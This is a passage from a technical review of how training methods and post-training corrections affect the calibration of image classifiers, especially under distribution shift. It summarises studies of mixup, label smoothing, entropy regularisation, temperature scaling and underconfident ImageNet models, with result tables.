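which is 0.86 at α = 0.2 and 0.67 at α = 1. Suppose $\sigma$ and the length of $\mu$ are both 1. With half as many parameters as images, the log-odds are 1.5 times too large, and mixup with α = 1 corrects them exactly. With one parameter per 100 images they are only 1% too large, and the same mixup leaves the classifier clearly underconfident. This agrees with the theorems of Zhang and colleagues: mixup can reduce ECE when $d$ is comparable to $n$, helps more as $d/n$ rises, and does harm when $d/n$ is close to zero.

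The pattern was similar in fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where mixup with α = 1 lowered ECE in larger networks and could raise it in small ones.

In the two-class model, mixup only rescales the log-odds. This is equivalent to temperature scaling with a temperature between 1 and 2, so the theory gives no reason to prefer mixup to a correction after training.

Another theorem by Zhang and colleagues shows that mixup still helps when the class means shift from $\pm\mu$ to $\pm\mu'$, provided that $(\mu' - \mu)\cdot\mu \le d/(2n)$. They describe this as a shift that is "not too large", but the condition rules out only shifts that make the classes easier to separate, so any shift that brings the classes closer together satisfies it. If the distance between the classes halves in the example above, the log-odds are 3 times too large without mixup and 2 times too large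 with α = 1. Mixup can at most halve the log-odds, so no value of α would fully correct them.

This theory is hard to apply to CLIP. Training only a new final layer on ImageNet uses 512 features and 1.28 million images, a ratio at which the theory predicts little benefit or some harm. Full fine-tuning changes far more parameters, but it does not produce a linear classifier with two classes.

### The evidence from networks trained from scratch

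The claim that mixup improves calibration comes from Thulasidasan and colleagues. They trained several convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and STL-10 (a small set of photographs in ten classes). Mixup generally gave lower ECE and overconfidence error than hard labels, and usually did better than label smoothing too. Their ResNet-18 results show how much the benefit depends on α.

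| Training method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ECE, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 95.1% | 0.023 | 78.3% | 0.049 |
| Label smoothing, 0.1 | 95.5% | 0.089 | 79.1% | 0.066 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 or 0.5 | 96.2% | 0.019 | 79.6% | 0.035 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.0% | 0.100 | 79.5% | 0.091 |

(The third row uses α = 0.4 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100.)

Raising α to 1 hardly changed accuracy but made ECE much worse than with hard labels. On CIFAR-10 the model was right 96% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.04 of the 0.10 ECE, and the rest must be underconfidence. Across the experiments, ECE was lowest for α between 0.2 and 0.4, while overconfidence error kept falling as α rose. Choosing α by overconfidence error alone would therefore make it too large.

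Part of the problem at large α may be that some blends resemble real images of a third class. The model then gets a soft label for an image it should classify with confidence.

On ImageNet, mixup and label smoothing both improved the calibration of a ResNet-50 and a larger ResNeXt-101. Mixup was better calibrated than label smoothing on the ResNeXt-101 but not on the ResNet-50, and its accuracy was about 0.4 points higher than that of the other methods. When training on the CIFAR datasets was extended to 1,000 epochs, the training loss with hard labels fell to zero, whereas mixup's stayed well above zero and its ECE did not rise.

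### Blending images without blending labels

Thulasidasan and colleagues tested whether mixup improves calibration simply because the network rarely sees the same image twice. They blended the images as usual but gave each blend the hard label of the image with the larger share. This version did not produce the calibration benefit of full mixup, so they concluded that hard labels contribute to overconfidence even when the training images are very varied.

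Later results are less clear-cut. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2023) also compared full mixup with a version that blends the images but keeps hard labels. The table gives ECE for a ResNet-34, in per cent.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmixed images, hard labels | 3.7 | 13.0 |
| Mixed images, hard labels, α = 0.1 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
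| Mixed images and labels, α = 0.1 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Mixed images, hard labels, α = 1 | 1.9 | 9.9 |
| Mixed images and labels, α = 1 | 12.3 | 11.9 |

Blending only the images helped in every case here. On CIFAR-100 with α = 0.1, it gave about half of full mixup's improvement. On CIFAR-10 with α = 1, adding the mixed labels made calibration much worse. Mixing the labels therefore affects confidence more than mixing the images does, but it doesn't always improve calibration.

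The reverse experiment supports this. In *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues mixed only the labels, and the models became less confident during training than models trained on mixed images with hard labels.

### Is a mixup model harder to correct?

That experiment was part of a broader objection. Wang and colleagues argue that a fair comparison applies temperature scaling to both models, because engineers can fit a temperature after training. They compared mixup at three values of α with hard-label training, using four sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and SVHN (a set of house-number photographs). Mixup had the lower ECE in 29 of the 48 comparisons before temperature scaling, but in only 7 afterwards.

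For a ResNet-152 on Tiny-ImageNet, mixup with α = 1 reduced ECE from 21.6% to 5.9%. After temperature scaling, however, the mixup model had a higher ECE (2.0%) than the model trained with hard labels (1.3%). Choosing the temperature on the test images didn't remove this gap, so a badly chosen temperature doesn't explain it.

Wang and colleagues blame the soft labels. Using only the fixed change from Carratino and colleagues' analysis, or mixing only the labels, gave some of the worst results after correction. Mixing only the images and keeping hard labels gave some of the best, but lost most of mixup's gain in accuracy. A likely reason, as with label smoothing, is that soft labels can erase differences in confidence between easy and hard images, which a single temperature can't restore.

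The harm was small, with mixup's ECE after correction never more than 1.1 points above that of hard labels. On CIFAR-100 with α = 0.1, mixup's ECE was lower for all four networks. The test images also came from the same source as the images used to fit the temperature. Under distribution shift, that temperature can leave much of the overconfidence in place, as the results for fine-tuned CLIP showed.

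Temperature scaling can also fail without a distribution shift. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) considers images that could belong to either of two classes. Suppose a photograph is equally likely to show a dog or a wolf. A network that has fitted every hard label will be almost certain of one class, depending on the labels of similar training images, when the correct probability is 0.5 for each. A higher temperature lowers the network's confidence, but it also spreads probability over all the other classes, including cars and aeroplanes.

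For networks that fit their training data in this way, Chidambaram and Ge proved that temperature scaling does no better than random guessing, even with the best possible temperature, when there are many classes and enough overlap. A modified form of mixup does much better because it also constrains the predictions between neighbouring training images. The proof requires blending one more image than there are dimensions in the data, which is impractical, but they conjecture that blending two is enough for real networks. In experiments, they created overlap by giving some training images wrong labels. Networks trained with ordinary mixup were then much better calibrated than those trained with hard labels.

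The two studies are compatible. Most images in the standard benchmarks have one clear answer, which favours temperature scaling, while mixup is more useful when many images are ambiguous. Mixup also suits some engineers who want to avoid a separate correction. *ADC-RANet* (2026) uses plain mixup in a classifier that stops computing once an early part of the network is confident enough. Overconfidence makes such a classifier stop too soon, and mixup adds no computation at test time.

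### Changing the pairs, the labels or the loss

Wang and colleagues' own remedy keeps the blended images but returns to hard labels. It blends the same two images twice, for example a dog and a cat with weights of 0.8 and 0.3 on the dog. If the network's outputs mix in the same proportions, one can solve two equations for the outputs of the unmixed images. Suppose the dog logit is 4.2 for the first blend and 2.2 for the second. It is then 5 for the dog image and 1 for the cat image, and training compares these recovered logits with the hard labels. After temperature scaling, the best version had a slightly lower average ECE than ordinary training on all four datasets and was 0.4 to 3.4 points more accurate.

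*RegMixup* (2022) adds the mixup loss to the ordinary loss on unmixed images. *RankMixup* relies less on the exact soft labels and uses the mixing weights to teach the network which images should get higher confidence.

Bouniot and colleagues mix similar images more strongly than dissimilar ones. An even mix of two similar dogs may look like another plausible dog, but an even mix of a dog and a lorry usually fits neither label. Their method divides the squared distance between the two images' features by the batch average and uses the result to set the Beta parameter. With the default settings, a pair at 0.8 times the average gets a parameter of about 5, and the larger share in the mix averages 0.62. A pair at 1.2 times the average gets a parameter of about 0.2, and the larger share averages 0.90.

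This answers the objection about correction fairly well. For a ResNet-101 on CIFAR-100, ECE after temperature scaling was 1.8% with hard labels, 2.6% with plain mixup and 1.1% with their method. They also tested several variants on shifted images without temperature scaling, and the table gives the ECE in per cent. CIFAR-100-C contains distorted CIFAR-100 images, and ViT-S/16 is a small transformer.

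| Training method | CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-101 | ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-R, ViT-S/16 | ImageNet-A, ViT-S/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 32.0 | 24.8 | 43.0 | 35.9 | 45.0 |
| Mixup | 17.7 | 19.2 | 37.9 | 29.3 | 41.1 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 23.0 | 17.8 | 37.4 | 31.1 | 41.8 |
| RegMixup | 17.0 | 22.7 | 40.1 | 32.6 | 44.4 |
| RankMixup | 31.0 | 24.8 | 43.8 | 37.4 | 46.8 |
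| Mixing by similarity | 9.9 | 19.9 | 36.9 | 28.6 | 39.3 |
| RegMixup, mixing by similarity | 6.9 | 18.4 | 34.9 | 26.2 | 38.3 |

Plain mixup beat hard labels in every column. RegMixup did worse than plain mixup on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, as one would expect if training on unmixed images with hard labels restores some confidence. Wang and colleagues' method also returns to hard labels, and it did worse than plain mixup in three of the five columns. Every method remained very overconfident on ImageNet-A, where accuracy was below 5% and ECE was at least 34%.

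Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Hot Labels*, argue that blended pixels are too unrealistic to teach a network much about real uncertainty. They instead generate mixed images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. From the same noise, it can produce a cat, a dog and animals in between. They don't use the requested proportions as labels, because a gradual change in proportions can turn one animal abruptly into the other. Instead, they compute each label from where the image lies between the two classes in CLIP's feature space.

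They also replace cross-entropy on the generated images with squared error. When a network can barely distinguish two blends, cross-entropy favours the one with the harder label, while squared error treats both equally. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images.

| Added training images | Labels | Loss on added images | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
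| None | Hard | – | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| Generated, one class each | Hard | Squared error | 10.8% | 2.5% |
| Mixup | Soft | Cross-entropy | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| Mixup | Soft | Squared error | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Generated, between classes | Soft | Cross-entropy | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Generated, between classes | Soft | Squared error | 1.3% | 1.3% |

More realistic images did little for calibration when their labels were hard. This is further evidence that soft labels matter, although the images in that row also differ from the in-between ones. The results are weaker evidence that realistic images matter. Changing only the loss brought ordinary mixup from 8.7% to 2.5%, and Luo and colleagues reached the same figure by replacing the blended images and keeping cross-entropy. Making both changes worked best, but it requires a diffusion model and well over 100,000 generated images.

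### Mixup in fine-tuning

Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks trained from scratch. The exceptions are two pretrained ResNets that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet. After temperature scaling, training with mixup gave a higher ECE than training with hard labels in five of six comparisons. For the ResNet-152, ECE was 2.0% with hard labels, 1.6% with mixup at α = 0.1, and 2.7% at both larger values of α. Wang and colleagues' objection seems to extend to fine-tuning, at least on in-distribution images and with stronger mixing.

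Mixup has also been tested directly on fine-tuned models with shifted images. It reduced overconfidence in all the CLIP results on ImageNet described earlier, but its effect on accuracy varied. The clearest benefit was on the tumour and wildlife images used by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, where mixup cut ECE by more than three quarters.

*Geodesic Multi-Modal Mixup for Robust Fine-Tuning* (2022) blends CLIP's embeddings instead of pixels. It blends them along the surface of the sphere on which they lie, and it mixes images with texts as well as with other images. When CLIP had to match photographs to captions, ordinary fine-tuning raised ECE from 1.9% to 2.3%, while the full method lowered it to 1.5%. In a separate test with 16 ImageNet photographs per class, average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, -A, -R and -Sketch fell from 47.8% to 42.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 43.8% with the method. The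 calibration test did not involve shifted images, so these results don't show that blending embeddings reduces overconfidence under shift.

For text, *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup* (2022) tests fine-tuned language models on familiar and shifted data. Its method mixes each example with one very similar and one very dissimilar example. Leaving out the dissimilar example raised ECE on shifted text for both models in every task. Bouniot and colleagues found that mixing dissimilar images made calibration worse on ordinary test images, so the best pairs may also depend on whether the test data differs from the training data.

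## Eight tasks with real shifts: label smoothing against correction after training

Label smoothing nearly halved the calibration error of fine-tuned CLIP, but that result comes from one kind of model and one training set, ImageNet. Roschewitz and colleagues tested label smoothing on eight tasks, four of them medical, with the kinds of shift that occur in real use, and compared it with corrections made after training. They did not test mixup. In the study by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, mixup had a much lower ECE than label smoothing on two of these tasks, Camelyon17 and iWildCam.

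| Task | Classes | Training images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 | Animals in broad groups | Other kinds of animal from the same groups |
| Entity30 | 30 | Photographs in broad groups | Other kinds of thing from the same groups |
| iWildCam | 182 | Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places |
| DomainNet | 345 | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches |
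| Camelyon17 | 2 | Tissue from three hospitals | Tissue from two other hospitals, stained differently |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | One collection | Another collection, with other scanners and patients |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | Retina photographs from one collection | Two collections from other countries |
| Breast density | 4 | Mammograms from one scanner | Mammograms from five other scanners, and another type of image from the first scanner |

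They trained 420 models. Six network designs were used on each task to train 240 models from random parameters. The other 180 started from foundation models, which are large models pretrained for general use. The foundation models were CLIP and SigLIP, trained on images with text, and DINOv2 and MAE, trained on images alone. On the medical tasks they added BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for biomedical images.

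Roschewitz and colleagues trained each network separately with five losses: cross-entropy on hard labels, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation, and focal loss, which gives less weight to images the model already classifies confidently. The smoothing strength was 0.05 on every task. They chose the strengths that gave the best average calibration on ordinary test images, because an engineer wouldn't have the shifted images in advance.

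### Entropy regularisation

Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all classes are equally likely. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtracted a multiple of it from the usual loss:

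$$L = -\log p_y - \alpha H(p)$$

The prediction for the dog photograph, with logits of 3, 1 and 0, has an entropy of 0.52. Doubling the logits lowers the entropy to 0.11. At α = 0.1, the strength that Roschewitz and colleagues used, the penalty for this drop adds 0.04 to the loss. But the cross-entropy falls by 0.15, so training still increases the logits, and the penalty stops their growth only much later.

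Label smoothing and entropy regularisation both penalise the predicted distribution $p$ for being far from the uniform distribution $u$, but they measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence in opposite directions. *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020) explains that label smoothing amounts to adding a multiple of $\text{KL}(u \,\|\, p)$ to the loss, and the entropy penalty to adding a multiple of $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, u)$.

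Label smoothing penalizes $\text{KL}(u \,\|\, p)$, which grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero, so it keeps some probability on every class. The entropy penalty uses $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, u)$, which can't exceed $\log K$. If a model divides its probability between dog and wolf, the entropy penalty does little to raise the probability of "lorry" from nearly zero. It also has little effect on a prediction that is already almost certain, because its gradient is small there.

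Roschewitz and colleagues combined the two because of these "symmetric effects". Another, simpler reason the pair might help is that it restrains confidence more than either part alone. The table shows the confidence that minimizes the loss on a single training image, at the strengths they used.

| Classes | Entropy regularisation | Label smoothing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Over 99.9% | 97.5% | 96.3% |
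| 17 | 99.9% | 95.3% | 91.2% |
| 345 | 98.7% | 95.0% | 85.6% |

Entropy regularisation does very little by itself here. It does much more when added to label smoothing, because label smoothing keeps predictions in the range where the entropy gradient is still large. But with 17 classes, label smoothing alone would reach the same 91.2% if its strength were about 0.09 instead of 0.05. The study used only one strength for each method, so we can't tell whether combining them has its own advantage or just regularises more strongly.

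The best strength may also vary by task. Pereyra and colleagues got their lowest error rates with α = 1.0 on handwritten digits and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. They were trying to improve accuracy and did not measure calibration.

### What the pair achieved without correction

For fine-tuned models, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the best calibration under shift on six of the eight tasks, but on three of those six it made calibration on ordinary test images worse. For models trained from scratch, the combination had the lowest shifted ECE on seven tasks, and on Living17 and Entity30 its ECE was half that of hard labels. Neither method alone was as consistent.

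The five losses gave similar accuracy, so the improvement came mainly from lower confidence. Lower confidence also explains the harm on ordinary images, where a model makes fewer mistakes and the same reduction can leave it underconfident.

The counts of tasks don't show how large the improvements were, and Roschewitz and colleagues plot the average for each task without listing the values. Still, a fixed setting that helps on most of eight very different tasks is better evidence for practical use than a setting tuned to one of them.

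### Correcting confidence with unrelated images

The pair's advantage largely disappeared once the researchers corrected the models after training. They tried temperature scaling and several more flexible methods, and no loss was consistently better than ordinary cross-entropy afterwards. For models trained from scratch, nearly all of the corrections left no statistically significant differences between the losses. The test compared dozens of combinations of loss and correction at once, so it could have missed small differences.

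The choice of images for fitting the correction mattered more than the loss. The most reliable results came from adding some images that had nothing to do with the task. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, had introduced this idea as part of a more complicated method. Roschewitz and colleagues applied it to ordinary temperature scaling, in three steps:

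1. Take the held-out images from the training source, with their usual labels.
2. Add about a tenth as many photographs from Textures, a public collection of surface patterns, and give each one a label that spreads probability evenly over all the classes.
3. Choose the one temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the combined set.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, and its top logit is always 6 above the other two. Its confidence is 99.5%, but it gets only 95% of 1,000 held-out images right. Ordinary temperature scaling picks a temperature of 1.65, which brings confidence down to 95%. Now add 100 texture photographs on which the classifier has the same logit gap. Each gives the predicted class a target of one third, so the average target is

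$$\frac{950 + 100/3}{1{,}100} \approx 0.894$$

The best temperature rises to 2.12 and confidence falls to 89.4%. If the classifier gets 70% of shifted images right and its logit gaps stay the same, its overconfidence on them falls from 25 points to 19. On ordinary images, it is now underconfident by almost 6 points.

The texture photographs provide confident errors, which are rare among the held-out images. As Kim and Kwon point out, every prediction on a texture is wrong, so lower confidence is always better there.

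The texture images used to set the temperature don't have to look like the shifted images. A photograph of woven cloth contains no information about how a new scanner changes a mammogram, but it shows how confident the classifier remains on an image it knows nothing about. A texture whose logits are all equal would have no effect on the temperature, and larger gaps between the logits raise it more. Classifiers that are very confident on unfamiliar images therefore get a stronger correction, which is useful if they are also too confident on shifted ones.

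This fits the results, in which the textures helped on medical tasks as well as on photographs, although Roschewitz and colleagues found the textures much further from the medical images than from the photographs in the networks' feature space. In the models trained from scratch, adding textures made a statistically significant difference to calibration under shift. Among the fine-tuned models, temperature scaling with textures gave the best average calibration across ordinary and shifted data on six of the eight tasks.

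The number of added images determines how cautious the correction is. Roschewitz and colleagues tried adding sets from 2% to 100% the size of the held-out set, and the best size depended on the task. They chose 10% because it was a good compromise between ordinary and shifted images on most tasks. The correction can still be too strong for ordinary images, and it would be a poor choice for a model that is already underconfident, as some newer ImageNet models are.

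Tomani (2021) had tried something similar in *Post Hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, altering the held-out images before fitting the correction. This improved calibration under shift, but Kim and Kwon report that it could leave a model worse calibrated on ordinary images than no correction would.

### Is a separate temperature for each image better?

Kim and Kwon's own method gives each image its own temperature, based on its free energy:

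$$F(z) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Unlike the softmax probabilities, the energy depends on the overall level of the logits. It is −3.2 for logits of 3, 1 and 0, and −103.2 for logits of 103, 101 and 100. Kim and Kwon found that images the model got wrong, and images from unfamiliar classes, tended to have higher energies than images it got right. They fit one bell curve to the energies of correct predictions and another to those of wrong ones, counting all predictions on the unrelated images as wrong. The method lowers an image's temperature if its energy is typical of correct predictions and raises it if its energy is typical of errors.

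For a DenseNet-201 trained on CIFAR-10, average ECE over ordinary and distorted test images was 12.9% without correction, 9.3% with temperature scaling and 4.5% with the energy method. On ImageNet the gain was smaller, from 5.5% with temperature scaling to 4.9% with the energy method.

In this comparison, only the energy method used unrelated images. When Roschewitz and colleagues used the same images with ordinary temperature scaling, it did at least as well as the energy method on their eight tasks. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the images, not the energies. Temperature scaling is also simpler to implement, since it has one parameter and needs almost no extra code.

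Unrelated images did not help ensembles, which average the probabilities of several models. In ensembles of three, adding textures often made calibration worse on both shifted and ordinary images. Averaging already lowers confidence wherever the models disagree, so adding textures probably lowered it too far. The study's best results came from ensembles of fine-tuned models in which each model had its own temperature, fitted on ordinary held-out images before averaging.

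### Pretraining and calibration under shift

Whichever correction the researchers used, models fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch and corrected with Kim and Kwon's method. Correction still helped the fine-tuned models, as Kim and Kwon's method and temperature scaling with textures both made them significantly better calibrated under shift.

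This is compatible with the finding that fine-tuning makes CLIP more overconfident, because the two results use different baselines. Fine-tuned CLIP is worse calibrated than the zero-shot model it came from, while Roschewitz and colleagues compare fine-tuned models with networks trained without pretraining. Fine-tuning can lose part of the benefit of pretraining and still leave a model better calibrated than one trained from scratch.

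Some of the improvement is due to accuracy. The fine-tuned models made fewer errors on shifted images, and higher accuracy limits how far confidence can exceed it. They also had lower ECE, but their advantage was clearest in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the hard label. This score rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

Model size doesn't explain the difference, because a ViT-B pretrained with DINOv2 was better calibrated than the same network trained from scratch, and among networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that calibration under shift improves with model size, but it compared leading models of the time, many of them pretrained on far more data than these eight tasks provide.

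### Satellite images under cloud

The results for correction after training look much less encouraging in *Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026). Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues tested 16 image encoders on four sets of satellite and aerial photographs. Eight had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, and the last was a baseline with random filters. They froze each encoder and trained only a final linear layer. They then fitted a temperature on 400 clean images and added artificial clouds to the test images at five levels of severity.

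At the third level, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Confidence fell much less.

| Pretraining | ECE, clean | ECE, cloud | ECE, cloud, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

Temperature scaling made almost no difference because there was little to correct on the clean images, where the ECE was about 0.035. Most of the classifiers needed a temperature close to 1, and dividing the logits by such a temperature barely changes the confidence on clouded images either.

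The averages also combine changes in opposite directions. Under cloud, temperature scaling lowered ECE by 0.066 for Prithvi, a satellite model, but raised it by 0.069 for Swin-Tiny, which was pretrained on ordinary photographs. Swin-Tiny was probably underconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature made it more confident, which worsened its calibration on cloudy ones.

This is consistent with the finding that correction can replace a special training loss. Lehmann and colleagues fitted the temperature only on clean images, and Roschewitz and colleagues also found that corrections fitted this way did worse under shift than those fitted with textures. After a correction, models trained with the five losses can be about equally well calibrated and still all be badly overconfident. Much of fine-tuned CLIP's overconfidence likewise remained after correction with a temperature fitted on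 ImageNet.

Lehmann and colleagues did not try unrelated images, but these would probably not have closed the gap of 40 points under heavy cloud. By the arithmetic of the three-class example, but with ten classes, adding a tenth as many textures would lower a confidence of 84% to about 77%, a drop of only 7 points. A temperature high enough to close the gap would make the classifier extremely underconfident in clear weather.

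Another of their experiments shows this trade-off. They replaced the linear layer with a Gaussian process, a model that averages over many possible classifiers instead of choosing one. This change roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud, but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

Confidence also became a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. On clean images, excluding the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on the rest, but this gain shrank to almost nothing as the clouds thickened. Using one temperature for all images can't do much to fix this. A better correction would need some other sign that an image is cloudy, and Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking for it in the encoder's features.

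The study also differs from the eight-task one in using artificial clouds and frozen encoders, so it does not show how fully fine-tuned satellite models would behave.

However, it does qualify the benefit of pretraining. The random-filter baseline had a higher ECE under cloud (0.65) than any pretrained encoder, which is consistent with the advantage that Roschewitz and colleagues found. But pretraining on satellite images did not help more than pretraining on ordinary photographs. The two groups of encoders had similar accuracy and calibration on clean images, and the satellite group had the higher average ECE in all 15 combinations of distortion type (including cloud, sensor noise and motion blur) and severity.

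Lehmann and colleagues think that the satellite encoders' features may change too little when an image deteriorates. If the features stay nearly the same, so do the logits and the confidence, even though the information needed to recognise the scene is lost. On a similarity scale where 1 means the features' arrangement is unchanged, the satellite encoders averaged 0.82 under distortion and the other encoders 0.61. Across encoders, higher similarity went with a larger increase in ECE, though the link was often weak. The groups also differ in network design, size and training methods, so the kind of pretraining images may not be the cause. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, had features nearly as stable as the group average but made the fewest confident errors on images whose features had changed most.

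## Newer ImageNet models that are underconfident

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found the underconfidence suspected in Swin-Tiny in three of the more accurate ImageNet models. Because these models start out underconfident, a distribution shift can improve their calibration, and a correction fitted on ordinary images can undo that advantage. Such models are commonly trained with soft labels, which probably cause much of the underconfidence, but the models also differ from older ones in several other ways.

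### Six models on ImageNet

Hekler and colleagues took six trained models from timm, a public library of image models, and compared three older designs with three newer ones.

| Model | Design | Training before ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (older) | Convolutional | None |
| ViT-B/16 (older) | Transformer | ImageNet-22K, with labels |
| Swin-S3-B (older) | Transformer | None |
| BEiT-B/16 (newer) | Transformer | ImageNet-22K, masked images, then labels |
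| EVA-S/14 (newer) | Transformer | ImageNet-22K, masked images |
| ConvNeXt-B (newer) | Convolutional | ImageNet-22K, with labels |

ImageNet-22K, also called ImageNet-21K, has about 14 million images in 21,841 classes, including the usual 1,000. In masked-image training, the network learns to predict the hidden parts of an image.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094. ViT was less accurate, at 81.8%, but its ECE was only 0.038. All three newer models had a higher ECE than the older ones, and plots of accuracy against confidence show that they were underconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%.

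ConvNeXt looks worse calibrated, by ECE alone, than the models Guo and colleagues tested in 2017, which included a ResNet-152 at 5.5% and a DenseNet-161 at 6.3%. The result also conflicts with *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, which found that the newest models of its time, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated.

The ranking changed under distribution shift. Hekler and colleagues tested the models on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet, which covered 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and motion blur, at five strengths. As the corruption got stronger, ECE rose for the older models and fell for the newer ones, although all became less accurate. On ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

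On ImageNet-A, the older models' calibration became much worse, while the newer models' ECE stayed about the same. ConvNeXt's was slightly lower than on ImageNet. The comparison is unfair to the ResNet-50, because ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced ConvNeXt, lists a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A as 0.0%. When a model gets every prediction wrong, its ECE equals its average confidence.

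### Underconfidence as a margin

Suppose a shift lowers accuracy by $d$ percentage points more than it lowers confidence. A model that starts out overconfident becomes $d$ points more overconfident. If the model instead starts out underconfident by $m$ points, the gap between its confidence and accuracy shrinks until $d$ reaches $m$, and beyond that the model is overconfident. The table shows how the gap changes for three initial gaps, in percentage points.

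| Extra fall in accuracy, $d$ | Starts 9 underconfident | Starts calibrated | Starts 4 overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 under | 0 | 4 over |
| 3 | 6 under | 3 over | 7 over |
| 6 | 3 under | 6 over | 10 over |
| 9 | 0 | 9 over | 13 over |
| 15 | 6 over | 15 over | 19 over |
| 20 | 11 over | 20 over | 24 over |

A falling ECE therefore doesn't mean that the model handles the shift well. On ImageNet-V2, $d$ may have been similar for the newer and older models. If no model crossed from underconfidence to overconfidence, the changes in ECE correspond to a $d$ of 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer models and 1.6 to 5.1 for the older ones. These ranges overlap, so the models' calibration before the shift accounts for much of the difference between the groups on this test set. Across all the shifts, however, Hekler and colleagues found that confidence rose less relative to accuracy in the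 newer models.

With this margin, a system that passes uncertain cases to a doctor would pass on more ordinary images than necessary. Hekler and colleagues suggest that in medicine this may be preferable to overconfidence, but that depends on how many extra cases the doctors can handle.

### How temperature scaling removes the margin

Temperature scaling raises the confidence of an underconfident model. On ordinary images, it reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021, but hardly changed Swin's.

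The correction moves the model from the second column of the table to the third. If it raises confidence by the same number of points on shifted images as on ordinary ones, the gap after correction is $d$, compared with $|d - m|$ without it. Correction therefore makes calibration worse once

$$d > \frac{m}{2}$$

For a margin of 9 points, this happens when accuracy falls 4.5 points more than confidence does. The uncorrected model is still underconfident at that stage.

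Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling and three more flexible corrections all gave EVA a higher ECE than no correction at the two highest levels of corruption. Temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 at level 4 and 0.034 at level 5. The corrections also raised EVA's ECE on ImageNet-V2, a much milder shift, so EVA's underconfidence was probably small compared with the effect of the shift.

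ConvNeXt had a larger margin, at 9.4 points. Its ECE was at most 3.7 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, less than half of that margin, and correction helped there, as the formula predicts. On ImageNet-A, correction raised its ECE, even though Hekler and colleagues describe ConvNeXt as still underconfident under severe shifts. These findings are hard to reconcile, because raising an underconfident model's confidence should improve its calibration unless the correction goes much too far. ConvNeXt may have been underconfident in some bins and overconfident in others.

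For ResNet and ViT, correction helped on both shifted sets, though less on ImageNet-A. These models were already overconfident, so the fitted temperature lowered their confidence. (Adding unrelated images when fitting the temperature, as Roschewitz and colleagues did, should preserve some of a newer model's margin, but Hekler and colleagues did not try it.)

Even after correction, the newer models had lower ECE under severe shift than the older ones. Correction had removed their underconfidence, so something else must explain the difference. Higher accuracy is one likely reason, since it limits how far confidence can exceed accuracy. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* reports 36.7% accuracy on ImageNet-A for a ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet and 62.3% for one pretrained on ImageNet-22K and fine-tuned on larger images.

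Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt where calibration matters, partly because temperature scaling easily fixes its underconfidence. That advice suits a model that will be used on images like its training data. If severe shifts are likely, it may be safer to leave the model uncorrected and accept some underconfidence on ordinary images.

### Which recipes use soft labels

Published training recipes for ImageNet models often combine label smoothing with mixup and CutMix. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each image covers. The ConvNeXt recipe uses all three in pretraining but only label smoothing in fine-tuning.

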